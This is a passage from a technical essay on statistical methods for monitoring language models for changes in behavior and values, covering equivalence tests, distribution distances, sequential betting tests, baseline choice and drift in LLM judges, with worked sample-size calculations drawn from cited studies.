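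The same change in a model can be easy or hard to detect depending on the model's settings. After Qwen was trained on data that was 75 percent harmful advice, its share of acceptable replies fell by 30 percentage points when it answered immediately and by about 1 point when it reasoned first. If replies are independent, a tester would need about 30 from each version to detect the 30-point drop and about 4,200 from each to detect the 1-point drop.

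## Showing that two models are close enough

A company that fine-tunes an approved model would usually like to report that the model's values have not changed. A nonsignificant result from a test for a difference can't support that claim, because a test with too few answers will usually miss a real difference. Suppose one model defends a certain white lie 30 percent of the time and another 40 percent. With 50 answers from each, the difference will fail to reach significance more than 80 percent of the time. If a nonsignificant result counted as proof that the models are the same, companies would have a reason to collect very little data.

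Two deployments of a model rarely have exactly the same output distribution, even if their weights are the same. With enough answers, a consistent test will therefore reject the hypothesis that the distributions are the same for almost any pair.

Harmless changes to a prompt can also produce differences that a test will detect. Acharyya and colleagues added dots to the initials in their question about R. A. Fisher, a change hardly anyone asking the question would care about, and the yes rate rose from 87.0 to 94.8 percent. (One caption in the paper gives the version with dots as whether he was "a great man", so the dots may not account for the whole change.) About 210 answers to each wording are enough to detect a difference of this size with 80 percent power. Their samples were large enough to detect a difference of 0.3 points.

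### A null hypothesis of harmless rewordings

Acharyya and colleagues deal with this by enlarging the null hypothesis. They no longer ask whether a new question gets exactly the same yes rate as the original. They ask whether its yes rate falls within the range of rates that harmless rewordings of the original produce:

1. List questions that mean the same as the original, and draw *m* of them at random.
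2. Ask each one *r* times and calculate its yes rate.
3. Ask the new question *r* times and calculate its yes rate.
4. Find the rewording whose rate is closest to that of the new question. Reject the null hypothesis if the gap is larger than a threshold ε.

The number of rewordings matters because a small sample of them may leave part of the range uncovered. Suppose the rates of all harmless rewordings are spread evenly between *a* and *b*, and the tester knows the rate of each rewording exactly. The chance that none of the *m* rewordings comes within ε of a rate at the edge of the range is (1 − ε/(*b* − *a*))^*m*, so keeping false alarms at or below α requires

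*m* ≥ |ln α| / |ln(1 − ε/(*b* − *a*))|

For example, with a range of 40 to 60 percent, a threshold of 2 points and α = 0.1, the tester needs 22 rewordings. The test always detects a question with a true rate of 38 percent, but it detects one with a rate of 39 percent only about a third of the time, even though that is also outside the range.

In practice the tester has to estimate the rates, so the test needs many more answers. The proof that false alarms are controlled requires the number of answers per rewording to grow faster than the square of the number of rewordings. Collecting more rewordings with the same number of answers to each also lowers power, because sampling noise is then more likely to bring at least one of their estimated rates close to that of the new question.

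For the Fisher question, Acharyya and colleagues varied his title, the form of his name, "was a" or "worked as a", and "statistician" or "biostatistician". Their test largely stopped rejecting the version with dots. It still had high power to detect a change from "statistician" to "eugenicist", and it could detect a change to "geneticist" with enough answers. The whole experiment took about 24 million answers, 100 hours on one graphics processor and $200.

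One run with a budget of five million answers shows how much power the test loses. The estimated range was 89.8 to 100 percent and the threshold was 8.5 points, so the test would reliably reject only if the yes rate fell to about 81 percent. It would almost never reject a rate of 85 percent, while an ordinary test can detect a fall from 90 to 85 percent with about 680 answers to each question. The test needs so many answers partly because it uses cautious mathematical bounds, which the paper describes as fairly loose. If a tester accepted approximate error rates, 2,400 answers to each of 22 rewordings would give every rate a standard error of about one point.

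The same idea could apply to two models. The tester would put a moral question to the reference model in many harmless wordings and check whether the tested model's rate falls within the resulting range. This seems reasonable if the aim is to ignore changes no larger than those caused by rephrasing a question. However, a reference model that is very sensitive to wording would have a wide range, so the tested model could differ greatly and still pass. The tester can reduce this problem by giving both models the same wordings and comparing their average rates. The tester also has to decide which wordings count as harmless. For example, some testers might have put "geneticist" on the list, because Fisher made major contributions to genetics as well as statistics.

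### Two one-sided tests

Equivalence testing reverses the hypotheses. If the reference model shows a behavior at a rate *p* and the tested model at a rate *q*, and Δ is the equivalence margin, then

H₀: |*q* − *p*| ≥ Δ
H₁: |*q* − *p*| < Δ

A Type I error now means declaring two models equivalent when they differ by the margin or more. Anyone who claims the models are close has to collect enough data to show it, and a small sample leaves the question undecided.

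The usual procedure is called two one-sided tests, or TOST. Donald Schuirmann analyzed it in 1987 as a way to decide whether two formulations of a drug reach the bloodstream in similar amounts, and Daniël Lakens wrote a primer on it in 2017. If *d* is the observed difference *q* − *p* and SE its standard error, the tester computes

(*d* + Δ)/SE and (Δ − *d*)/SE

A large left-hand ratio is evidence that the tested model's rate is not lower by Δ or more, and a large right-hand ratio is evidence that it is not higher by Δ or more. The tester declares equivalence at the 5 percent significance level if both ratios exceed 1.645. The tester does not need to correct for running two tests, because the true difference can lie beyond only one end of the margin, and the test for that end wrongly rejects at most 5 percent of the time.

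The procedure gives the same answer as checking whether the 90 percent confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between −Δ and +Δ. The interval is 90 percent rather than 95 because each of the two tests leaves out 5 percent at one end.

Suppose the reference model gives a certain answer 30.0 percent of the time in the sample and the tested model 31.5 percent, and the parties have agreed on a margin of 5 points:

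| Answers per model | 90% interval for the difference | Larger of the two p-values | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | −3.9 to 6.9 points | 0.14 | Undecided |
| 1,000 | −1.9 to 4.9 points | 0.045 | Equivalent |
| 10,000 | 0.4 to 2.6 points | Below 0.0001 | Equivalent |

With 400 answers per model, equivalence could not have been shown. At rates near 30 percent, the confidence interval extends about 5.3 points to either side of the observed difference, so it would not fit within the margin even if the observed rates were identical. With 10,000 answers, an ordinary test would also find a difference (p ≈ 0.02). The two results are consistent because the models differ by less than the margin.

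Schuirmann compared TOST with an older practice, which treated two drugs as equivalent if a test found no significant difference and had 80 percent power to detect a difference large enough to matter. The power requirement rules out very small samples. Yet under this rule the two models would count as equivalent with about 2,000 answers each but not with 10,000, even though the larger sample gives far stronger evidence that they are close.

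The number of answers needed for equivalence depends on the margin and on how far apart the models really are:

| True rates | Margin | Answers per model for 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 30% and 30% | 5 points | 1,440 |
| 30% and 31.5% | 5 points | 2,150 |
| 30% and 30% | 2 points | 9,000 |
| 30% and 31.5% | 2 points | 105,000 |
| 30% and 30% | 1 point | 36,000 |

If two models are identical, showing that they are equivalent takes about as many samples as detecting a difference the size of the margin. The number of samples needed rises steeply if the true difference is close to the margin, so a tester who expects a small change should plan to collect more.

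For a harmful behavior, only an increase matters, so the tester can drop the test for a decrease and needs somewhat fewer answers. If two models both give a dangerous answer 1 percent of the time, showing that the rate hasn't risen by half a percentage point takes about 4,900 answers per model, compared with 6,800 for showing that it hasn't moved by that much in either direction.

### Margins for whole distributions

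A tester who doesn't want to pick one behavior can set a margin δ for the MMD:

H₀: MMD(P, Q) ≥ δ
H₁: MMD(P, Q) < δ

The permutation test doesn't work here because reshuffling shows how the statistic behaves when the models are identical, and the tester needs to know how it behaves when they are exactly δ apart. Gretton and colleagues proved that the estimate is approximately normal in large samples when the distributions differ. An approximate equivalence test therefore adds 1.645 standard errors to the estimate and declares equivalence if the total is below δ. The approximation is poor if δ is as small as the sampling noise.

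Gretton and colleagues also proved a bound that holds at every sample size, for any kernel with values between 0 and 1. When the square root of the MMD is estimated from *N* completions per model, with self-pairs included, the probability that the estimate differs from the true value by more than 4/√*N* + *t* is at most 2*e*^(−*t*²*N*/4). Even if the estimate were zero, a tester relying on this bound would need more than 6,100 completions per model to be 95 percent sure that the true MMD is below 0.01. The bound doesn't depend on how many different completions are possible, so it applies to long texts as well as one-word answers.

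It is hard to tell which differences a given δ permits, though. For a yes/no question with the one-hot kernel, the MMD is 2(*p* − *q*)², so a 5-point difference in the probability of yes corresponds to δ = 0.005. Now suppose each answer has 50 one-token words and the models differ only in the verdict, which is yes 80 percent of the time for one model and 20 percent for the other. The Hamming MMD, divided by the length, is 2 × 0.6²/50, or 0.0144, so even a margin of 0.02 would allow this reversal. One way to choose δ is to measure the distance between deployments that the tester already accepts, such as the two numerical precisions that Gao and colleagues treated as legitimate. This would at least tie δ to a known difference, but the margin could still allow a change in one important word.

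A margin for the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, would be easier to interpret. If the distance is 0.05, no event can differ in probability by more than 5 percentage points between the models, including events the tester defines later. But checking such a margin can take far more samples. This is called tolerant testing, because the test has to tolerate small differences and still reject large ones.

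In 2011, Gregory and Paul Valiant determined how many samples tolerant testing needs, in *Estimating the Unseen* and a companion paper. With *k* possible outcomes, distinguishing pairs of distributions at most 0.1 apart from pairs at least 0.4 apart requires a number of samples proportional to *k*/log *k* in the worst case. Chan and colleagues showed that distinguishing identical distributions from ones at least 0.4 apart requires a number proportional to *k*^(2/3). Ignoring constant factors, a million outcomes require about 72,000 samples for tolerant testing and 10,000 for testing equality. A trillion outcomes require about 36 billion and 100 million.

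Testing whether two models are close enough can take more samples than testing whether they are identical. If two models are identical, the same answer turns up in both samples as often as chance predicts, and a clear departure from that is enough to reject equality. If small differences are acceptable, the tester has to estimate how much probability lies on answers that one model gives more often than the other. When most answers are rare, the tester needs enough samples to see a large share of them.

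For a yes/no question, showing equivalence takes about as many answers as detecting a difference. With 1,440 answers, a tester can show equivalence within 5 points, and with about 1,370, detect a rise from 30 to 35 percent. A tester who needs a margin should therefore reduce the answers to a few labels or accept the weaker guarantee of a kernel distance.

### Margins in three papers from 2026

In *Response drift across frontier large language models*, Aledhari, Aledhari and colleagues (2026) had 47 people put 62 questions to ten models and rate how faithfully each answer matched an expert's. The researchers converted the ratings into a deviation score from 0 (completely faithful) to 100 percent. Eight models had average scores between 77.6 and 80.5 percent. All 28 pairs of those eight models passed the equivalence test with a margin of 5 points, and 24 passed with a margin of 3 points.

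The paper describes a version of the test that treats the two models' scores as independent samples. Under that version, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-235B, which are 2.9 points apart, would narrowly fail to show equivalence within 5 points (p ≈ 0.06, calculated from the reported effect size). The published results are consistent with a test on the question-by-question differences, which is the better choice because every model answered the same questions.

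They justify the 5-point margin by arguing that the other two models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, scored 30 to 48 points lower across subjects, so 5 points would be negligible for choosing a model. But in one subject, professional knowledge, the gap was only 19 points, and 5 is about a quarter of that. This reasoning also makes the margin depend on which other models happened to be in the study. If the two best models had scored 70 percent, it would have led to a much smaller margin, although a 5-point difference would have meant the same to a user.

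Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *NOLLI*, used a margin of 10 points. They generated logic puzzles in English and Korean with the same settings and tested whether each model solved them equally often in both languages. On eight types of puzzle, with 2,400 puzzles per language, the gaps ranged from 2.7 points in favor of Korean to 5.0 in favor of English. All 12 models that could solve more than a few percent of the benchmark passed. For three puzzle types, they could match the items one to one, and an ordinary test on those items found a difference for four of the models, which they call "statistically distinguishable, practically equivalent".

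Choi and colleagues chose a margin of 10 points because the benchmark sorts puzzles into three levels of difficulty, each with a tolerance of 10 points. That is a good reason to use the margin when claiming that translation does not move a puzzle to another level, but it would be a weak justification for telling Korean speakers that a model works as well for them as for English speakers. Choi and colleagues also say that equivalence within the margin doesn't imply equal accuracy. Based on their published accuracies, 10 of the 12 models would also have met a margin of 5 points, before any correction for testing 12 models. DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.5-27B would have needed margins of a little over 7 points.

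A third option is to report how large the difference could still be. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) altered the internal computations of eight open-weight models and asked them whether anything had changed. It measured their success by AUROC, the probability that an altered run gets a higher detection score than an unaltered one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 50 percent. Over 11,216 pairs of runs, the AUROC was about 50.07 percent, and an equivalence test bounded the advantage over guessing below 0.15 percentage points. The bound is probably this tight because the models often gave the same answer to both runs. Without ties, the standard error for that many pairs would have been about 0.4 points.

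For any comparison, a tester can report the tightest margin the data support, which is the end of the 90 percent interval farther from zero. In the example of 30.0 and 31.5 percent, that margin is 6.9 points with 400 answers per model and 4.9 points with 1,000. The tester can say with 95 percent confidence that the true difference is no larger, and readers can compare the figure with the margin they consider appropriate. Reporting it is misleading only if the tester rounds 4.9 up to 5 and presents that as a margin chosen in advance.

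Ferrara's results also show that an equivalence claim covers only the output that was tested. One model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, gave the same yes/no report in every usable trial, so its report was no better than guessing. But its stated confidence separated altered from unaltered runs with an AUROC of 64.7 percent. Likewise, an equivalence result for a model's verdicts would not show whether the model now expresses them with more certainty.

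### Where a margin for values can come from

None of these three reasons applies directly to values. Harm is the most relevant consideration, and it depends on how bad each additional case is and how often the situation arises. Suppose a service has 10,000 conversations a day with people in despair, and its operator can accept at most one additional harmful answer a day. The margin is then 1 in 10,000, or 0.01 percentage points. If the tested model gives no harmful answers in 30,000 test conversations, the rule of three puts its rate below that level, so any rise must be smaller too. If both models give harmful answers once in 1,000 conversations, showing that the rate hasn't risen by 0.01 percentage points takes about 1.2 million answers from each.

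A margin of several percentage points may be reasonable for a shift in how often a model defends white lies. Calculating the margin requires someone to say how many additional bad answers are acceptable. That may be uncomfortable, but choosing a round number like 5 points also means accepting some number of bad answers, up to 50,000 more a day on a service with a million relevant daily conversations.

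A fixed margin in percentage points is also a bad choice if the behaviors differ in frequency, since a margin of 5 points would let a behavior rise from 1 to 5 percent. Drug regulators commonly use a ratio instead and require its 90 percent confidence interval to lie between 80 and 125 percent. Showing that two identical models meet that standard takes about 800 answers from each if the behavior occurs in 30 percent of answers, and about 34,000 from each if it occurs in 1 percent.

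Variation between runs of an unchanged model sets a lower limit on the margin. Kaplan found differences of up to 3 points between servers, so an unchanged model would sometimes have failed a test with a 2-point margin. But this variation is a poor guide to how much change is acceptable. The 14-point swings that Tschisgale and Wulff measured don't show that a permanent shift of that size in a model's values would be harmless.

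When people label the answers, their disagreement limits how precisely a tester can measure a shift. In the study by Aledhari and colleagues, leaving out any one of the 47 raters moved a model's average by at most 0.8 points, so a 5-point margin was well above any single rater's effect. If the labels are noisier than that, the tester needs more raters or a wider margin.

People also disagree more about some moral questions than others, which is a good argument for setting different margins for different questions. When people are evenly divided on a dilemma, a model that moves from 50 to 60 percent yes still reflects a common range of opinion, but almost any move on whether torture for fun is acceptable would be alarming. Disagreement is a weaker argument for wide margins on controversial questions, because a model advises millions of people. If ten percent of them get different advice on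 abortion after an update, the change goes in the same direction for all of them, whereas differences between individual human advisers partly cancel out.

The parties should fix the margin before anyone sees the data, whatever the reason for it. A company that wants to pass benefits from a wide margin, so a regulator or customer should have a say in setting it. The same applies to the tolerance in Richter and colleagues' test for continuous monitoring.

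### Averages that hide a reversal

Even a well-justified margin can miss large changes on individual questions if it applies only to an average. With 100 questions, a model could completely reverse its answers on five of them and the average would move by only 5 points, or by less if some reversals cancel out.

Two models can pass an equivalence test on their average scores even if they differ widely on individual questions. In scores published by Aledhari and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 47.0 percent and Gemini 3 Flash 49.4 percent, a difference of 2.4 points, but their scores on individual questions differed by 23 points on average. Claude scored 21.7 percent and Gemini 87.8 percent on one coding question, while on another Claude scored 68.4 percent and Gemini 8.0 percent. With 62 questions, the confidence interval for the average difference is too wide to establish equivalence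 within 5 points, but the two models would pass with about 350 questions of the same kind and the same averages. These scores are ratings of quality, but the calculation would be the same for approval rates.

Two models can be judged equivalent and still differ widely on one question. Perplexity and GitHub Copilot, which were judged equivalent, differed by 0.3 points overall and by no more than about 6 points on 61 of the 62 questions. On the remaining question, which was about safety, they scored 63.4 and 43.2 percent. Part of that gap may be due to chance, since it is the largest of 62.

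The natural approach is to require the models to pass an equivalence test on every question. This needs no correction for multiple tests, because if the models differ by more than the margin on some question, they can pass only if the test for that question makes an error, which happens at most 5 percent of the time. This is the same as testing whether the largest true difference on any question is smaller than the margin.

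Testing each question separately reduces power, because identical models must pass every test. With 20 questions, yes rates near 30 percent and a margin of 5 points, identical models need about 2,900 answers per question, or 59,000 per model, to have an 80 percent chance of passing all the tests. Testing the average over the same 20 questions needs 1,440 answers per model in total. A sensible compromise is to use two margins, for example 5 points for the average and 15 for any single question. That takes about 330 answers per question, or 6,500 per model, and would catch any large reversal on the questions in the set. Questions on which even a small change would be serious can have a tighter margin.

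The largest observed gap is not a good substitute for a test, because it can be large by chance alone. If two identical models each answer 20 such questions 100 times apiece, the largest gap will typically be about 14 points. A tester who treated every gap of that size as a real difference would reject almost any model, but ignoring all such gaps could mean missing a real reversal.

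## Testing the same model again and again

A provider can change a model at any time, so people who depend on one usually want to check it repeatedly. If a tester makes 20 independent checks of a model that never changes, each at a significance level of 5 percent, the probability of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64.

The low-temperature checks that Chauvin and colleagues developed are cheap enough to run every hour, but 8,760 checks a year at the 5 percent level would produce about 440 false alarms even if the model never changed. A tester who plans exactly 20 checks can use the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5 percent level by the number of checks. Each check then runs at 0.25 percent, which reduces its power. This correction doesn't work for testing that continues indefinitely, because the number of checks must be fixed in advance.

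### Stopping at a significant result

The same problem arises within a single comparison if the tester checks the p-value as answers come in and stops once it falls below 0.05. Successive checks share most of their data, so false alarms accumulate more slowly than with independent checks. For a comparison of two averages, the false alarm rate is about 25 percent with 20 evenly spaced checks and 37 percent with 100. With no limit on the number of checks, it approaches 100 percent. *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* (2026) explains that a p-value is valid only if the tester fixes the sample size in advance.

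*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) simulated a common way to monitor a language-model judge. After every new score, the monitor tested at the 5 percent level whether the judge's recent scores had moved relative to human ratings. It raised a false alarm in 75 percent of runs on one dataset and 67 percent on another. A test by betting on the same data raised a false alarm in 3 percent of runs.

### Betting against the null hypothesis

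Testing by betting replaces the p-value with imaginary wealth, which the tester may check at any time. The tester starts with a wealth of 1 and, before seeing each new observation, bets that the two models differ. The payoffs must be set so that nobody can expect to make money if the null hypothesis is true, which is why a large wealth is evidence against it.

Take a yes/no moral question. The tester collects one answer from each model at a time and bets 35 percent of the current wealth that the tested model says yes more often:

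| Tested model | Reference model | Wealth is multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 1.35 |
| No | Yes | 0.65 |
| Same answer | Same answer | 1 |

If both models output "yes" equally often, a win and a loss are equally likely, so the expected wealth stays at 1. This is true whatever the rate of "yes" is, so the tester doesn't need to know it.

For a significance level of 5 percent, the tester rejects the null hypothesis as soon as wealth reaches 1/0.05 = 20. Ville's inequality, published by Jean Ville in 1939, guarantees that if the null hypothesis is true, the probability of wealth ever reaching 20 is at most 5 percent, even if the tester keeps betting forever. To see why, suppose the tester stops betting once wealth reaches 20. This is also a betting strategy, so the expected wealth under the null hypothesis is still at most 1. If wealth reaches 20 with probability *r*, the expected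 wealth is at least 20*r*, so *r* is at most 1/20. According to *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022), Ville called this the theorem of gamblers' ruin, because a gambler who starts with little is unlikely to win the casino's entire capital.

Statisticians call a wealth record with this guarantee an e-process. If the null hypothesis allows many distributions, the guarantee must hold for each of them. *E-values as statistical evidence* (2026) therefore describes an e-process as the smallest wealth across simultaneous games, one for each distribution.

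### How quickly wealth grows

Suppose the reference model says yes 30 percent of the time and the tested model 47 percent. The tester wins a bet with probability 0.47 × 0.70 = 0.329 and loses with probability 0.30 × 0.53 = 0.159. The average change in the logarithm of wealth is

0.329 × ln 1.35 + 0.159 × ln 0.65 ≈ 0.03

per pair of answers. Wealth after *n* pairs is therefore typically around *e*^(0.03*n*), which is 4.5 after 50 pairs and 20 after 100. Luck makes a big difference, though. By a rough calculation, half of all tests would reject within about 80 pairs, and one in ten would need more than 200.

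A tester who bet 90 percent of the wealth each time would soon lose almost all of it even though the models differ, because every loss would leave only a tenth. Betting in the wrong direction also loses money. A tester who doesn't know whether the yes rate will rise or fall can split the initial wealth evenly between the two directions, because an average of e-processes is also an e-process. One half then has to grow by a factor of 40, which takes about 23 more pairs in this example.

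The tester can also use a formula to choose the stake from earlier results. *Nonparametric Two-Sample Testing by Betting* (2021) uses one that guarantees a minimum wealth. If wins and losses in the example occurred at exactly their expected rates, this guarantee would ensure that wealth reached 20 by about 820 pairs. That is a worst-case figure, but it shows that a tester who doesn't know the best stake may need many more pairs.

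Being free to stop at any time reduces power somewhat. *Predicting fixed-sample test decisions enables anytime-valid inference* (2026) reports that e-processes often lose a substantial amount of power when there is a maximum sample size. In the example, an ordinary one-sided test has 80 percent power with about 98 answers per model. To reach the same power, the betting test needs a maximum of about 150, even with the best stake. A tester who commits to a maximum can recover some of the loss, because *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) shows that a threshold below 1/α is then enough. With a maximum of 150 pairs and a yes rate of 30 percent under the null hypothesis, the threshold would be roughly 15 instead of 20. The tester may still stop earlier but may not continue past 150.

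A change that comes late is harder to detect, because the tester may have lost most of the wealth by then. With a fixed stake of 35 percent, 1,000 pairs from two identical models would typically reduce the wealth to about a trillionth of its starting value, and winning that back would take about 900 pairs. The tester can instead divide the initial wealth into 52 equal parts and start betting with a new one each week. A part that starts just after the change needs about 230 pairs to grow from 1/52 to 20 at 3 percent per pair. The false alarm rate for the whole year remains at most 5 percent.

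### The behavioral shift test

Richter and colleagues apply testing by betting to behavior scores between 0 and 1, and a small neural network learns how to bet. The tester chooses a significance level α and a tolerance ε, which is the largest change to ignore. The test then works like this:

1. Send a new prompt to both models and score the two completions. Call the reference model's score *b* and the tested model's score *b*′.
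2. Apply the current betting function φ to both scores and calculate the factor *S* = [1 + φ(*b*) − φ(*b*′)] / *e*^ε.
3. Multiply the wealth by *S*. If the result is at least 1/α, stop and report a change larger than the tolerance.
4. Otherwise, retrain φ on all the scores so far to maximize the average of ln[1 + φ(*b*) − φ(*b*′)], and return to step 1.

The function φ learns to give high values to scores typical of the reference model and low values to scores typical of the tested model. Its values must lie strictly between −½ and ½, so no bet can reduce the wealth to zero. In the yes/no example, φ would be 0.175 for no and −0.175 for yes, which gives the factors 1.35 and 0.65 when ε is zero. With finer scores, the test can also detect a change that leaves the average the same, such as a shift from mildly toxic answers to a mixture of harmless and very toxic ones.

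Step 2 must use a φ trained only on earlier scores. If φ were also trained on the scores being bet on, the tester could expect to make money even from identical models. In most of the experiments, Richter and colleagues retrained φ after every 100 prompts instead of after every prompt.

The tester divides the whole factor for each pair of scores by *e*^ε. With batches, the tester multiplies the factors of all the pairs, so a batch of 100 pairs is divided by *e*^(100ε). The proof of false alarm control depends on this division. Richter and colleagues measure change by the neural net distance, which is the largest difference between the average of φ(*b*) and the average of φ(*b*′) over all allowed φ. If this distance is at most ε, the numerator is at most 1 + ε on average. Since 1 + ε is never larger than *e*^ε, the expected factor is at most 1, and Ville's inequality applies.

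### Results for toxicity and translation

In the first experiment, Richter and colleagues trained three open-weight models (Llama3 8B, Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B) on harmful answers and saved ten intermediate versions (checkpoints) of each. The models continued texts from the public RealToxicityPrompts dataset, and Google's Perspective API estimated what share of readers would find each continuation toxic. With zero tolerance and a significance level of 5 percent, the test detected even the Llama checkpoints closest to the original almost 80 percent of the time within 2,000 prompts. It needed fewer prompts for checkpoints that differed more. Adding random noise to the scores slowed detection but didn't reduce the eventual detection rate.

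When both sets of answers came from the same original model, the false alarm rate stayed below 5 percent over 4,000 prompts. When each of the ten Llama checkpoints was compared with itself, nine produced no false alarms and one had a rate of 8 percent. Each rate comes from only 24 runs, so 8 percent means two false alarms. Even if the true rate were 5 percent, two or more would occur by chance about a third of the time. The proof is better evidence that the test controls false alarms than these small experiments are.

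For comparison, they ran a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on all the accumulated scores after every 25 prompts. It raised false alarms in 4 of 72 runs, compared with 1 of 72 for the betting test, but this difference is too small to show much. Repeating the test up to 160 times should have caused many more false alarms, so the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test is probably too conservative here, for the same reason as in Zhu and colleagues' experiments.

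In a second experiment, Richter and colleagues trained five versions of Llama3, each on a different group of ordinary tasks. The training made the model's answers more toxic on average, and the version trained partly on detecting stereotypes became more toxic than a version deliberately trained to refuse less. They first set the tolerance to 0.0038, their estimate of the distance between Llama3 and the same model with different sampling settings, including a temperature of 1.2 instead of 0.7. The test detected all five versions in every run of 4,000 prompts. With a tolerance of 0.076, the estimated distance between Llama3 and the version trained to refuse less, the test consistently detected none of the five.

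The translation experiment used BLEU, which scores how closely a translation matches a human one. Llama3 8B averaged 0.168 with a simple prompt and 0.177 with worked examples in the prompt. The tolerance was set to the distance between these two conditions, about 0.007. Aya-23-8B, a multilingual model, averaged 0.297, and the test detected the difference in nearly all of 32 runs after 100 prompts.

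With larger models, the worked examples made much more difference, so the tolerance rose to 0.060. The test then detected no difference between Llama3 70B and Aya-23-35B in ten runs of up to 600 prompts, although Aya's average score was 55 percent higher. A tolerance based on an apparently harmless variation can therefore cause the test to miss a large change in behavior.

### What the tolerance permits

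The null hypothesis of this test is that behavior has changed by at most ε. A rejection is therefore evidence of a larger change, but the absence of a rejection doesn't show that the change is small. An equivalence test, such as two one-sided tests, starts from the opposite hypothesis. Suppose a tester allows a change of 5 points in how often a model defends a white lie, and uses ordinary tests of fixed size:

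| Observed rates | Answers per model | Test with a 5-point tolerance | Equivalence test with a 5-point margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% and 40% | 100 | No alarm | Equivalence not shown |
| 30% and 31% | 2,000 | No alarm | Equivalent |
| 30% and 40% | 2,000 | Alarm | Equivalence not shown |

The tolerance test gives the same result in the first two rows, but only the second row is good evidence that the models are close. To get such evidence from continuous monitoring, a tester can run two more betting games, one against the hypothesis that the rate has risen by at least 5 points and one against the hypothesis that it has fallen by at least 5 points. If both reach a wealth of 20, the tester can declare equivalence at the 5 percent level.

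Richter and colleagues' test can also miss changes well above the tolerance, however many answers the tester collects. In the yes/no example, the neural net distance between rates of 30 and 47 percent is about 0.17 if φ may come close to ±½. The best possible bet increases the logarithm of wealth by 0.03 per pair, and the tolerance subtracts ε from this. With ε at 0.01, the test takes about 150 pairs on average, compared with 100 without the tolerance. With ε at 0.05, wealth shrinks by about 2 percent per pair, and the test will usually never reject, even though the distance is more than three times the tolerance. Wealth would grow only if the tested model's yes rate exceeded about 52 percent.

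This contradicts the paper's proposition that some bet has positive growth whenever the distance exceeds ε. The proposition is true if ε is zero, because the tester can make the stakes so small that losses from noise hardly matter. If ε is positive, small stakes earn too little to offset the tolerance. The mistake affects only the claim about power, so rejections are still trustworthy. Detection rates in the experiments did fall off near the estimated distances, probably because Richter and colleagues calculated those estimates from the average growth of wealth and not from their definition of distance.

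### Comparing with the last version or the first

A company that releases a new version every month can compare each one with the previous version or with a fixed baseline. Suppose the rate at which a model defends a white lie starts at 30 percent and rises by one point a month. With 500 answers from each version, a test against the previous version detects the change about 6 percent of the time, barely more often than it would raise a false alarm. After a year the rate is 42 percent, and a test against the original version detects the difference 98 percent of the time. An equivalence test with a 5-point margin has the same weakness when it compares consecutive versions, because each version can be equivalent to the last while the total change far exceeds the margin.

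Drug researchers call this kind of gradual decline bio-creep. It can happen when each new drug only has to be almost as good as the one before. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated the same problem for software that diagnoses patients. Each update lost 2.5 percentage points in either sensitivity or specificity and gained 1.25 in the other, alternating between the two. An update was approved if it improved one measure and lost no more than 5 points in the other. When each update was compared only with the latest approved version, both measures ended up well below where they started.

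Comparing only with the original version caused a different problem. In another simulation, the software improved at first and then alternately got worse and better. Updates that lost earlier improvements could still pass because they were better than the original, and this policy did about as badly as approving everything. Feng and colleagues instead compare each update with every version approved so far, using stricter significance levels to allow for the number of tests. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) points out that such methods control errors only if the data come from the same distribution throughout. Someone testing language models can largely meet this condition by drawing prompts from a fixed collection instead of from current users' conversations.

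For a model's values, comparing it with the original version is usually more important than comparing it with the previous one, because the original is the version a regulator approved. Comparing it with the previous version still helps show which update caused a change. If the regulator approves a deliberate change, such as fewer unnecessary refusals, the new version should become the baseline for refusals, while the old baseline stays in use for everything else. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) mentions that fixed baselines may be inadequate for agents that keep learning after deployment. Testers of such agents have to decide beforehand which kinds of change to expect.

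### What to store

A fixed baseline is useful only if the tester can still compare new answers with it after the provider has withdrawn the old model. For an open-weight model, it is enough to keep the weights, the software and the settings. For any other model, the tester should store these while the model is still available:

- every prompt, including any system prompt, and how often each is to be used
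- the decoding settings, the exact model version and the time of each request
- the full text of the completions, and not only their scores
- the scoring method, with its version and instructions

The number of stored answers limits how long a test can run. Suppose the reference model answers yes 30 percent of the time and the tester has stored 1,000 of its answers. The yes rate among the stored answers will typically be off by about 1.4 percentage points. A tester who treats that rate as exact and keeps collecting answers from an unchanged model will eventually detect this error and report a change. In a betting test, each stored answer should therefore appear in only one pair. A test of the next version can reuse the stored answers, but it has to start with an untrained betting function, because the old one was already trained on those answers. The tests of different versions are not independent,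 since an unusual set of stored answers can cause false alarms in several of them.

### When the behavior score itself changes

The judge that scores behavior is often another company's model, which can also change. When Li replaced one Gemini judge with another, average scores for the same answers moved by up to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. Giving the original judge stricter instructions lowered some averages by as much as 0.23. If the judge changed between two tests, such a shift would look like a change in the tested model.

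A tester who knows about the update can fix the problem by rescoring the stored completions with the new judge. A betting test with zero tolerance can then continue with its current wealth, because the same judge scores both completions in each new pair, so the bets remain fair. With a positive tolerance, the tester has to choose ε again and start a new test, because the same value may allow a different amount of change under the new score.

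A provider may also update a judge without telling anyone. To detect this, Li uses anchors, which are stored answers with human ratings. The current judge regularly rescores randomly chosen anchors, and a separate betting test checks whether the average gap between its scores and the human ratings has changed. Changes in the monitored model can't affect the anchors, so an alarm from this test points to a change in the judge. If the main test raises an alarm, the system waits for 300 more answers before blaming the monitored model, in case the anchor test also raises one.

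With 200 anchors and one new anchor score for every five answers, Li's method detected the replacement of the judge in all 60 runs on general assistant answers and in 50 of 60 on summaries. With 50 anchors and one score for every 20 answers, it detected the replacement in 4 of 60 runs on each dataset. Results with the stricter instructions were harder to interpret because those instructions also triggered alarms in the main test. On assistant answers, the method identified a change in the judge in 110 of 120 runs and attributed the change only to the monitored model in the other 10. The monitored model had also changed in half of the 120 runs, but the method reports only a change in the judge when both tests raise an alarm in time. A tester who gets that report should score the stored and new completions with the same judge before concluding that the model hasn't changed.

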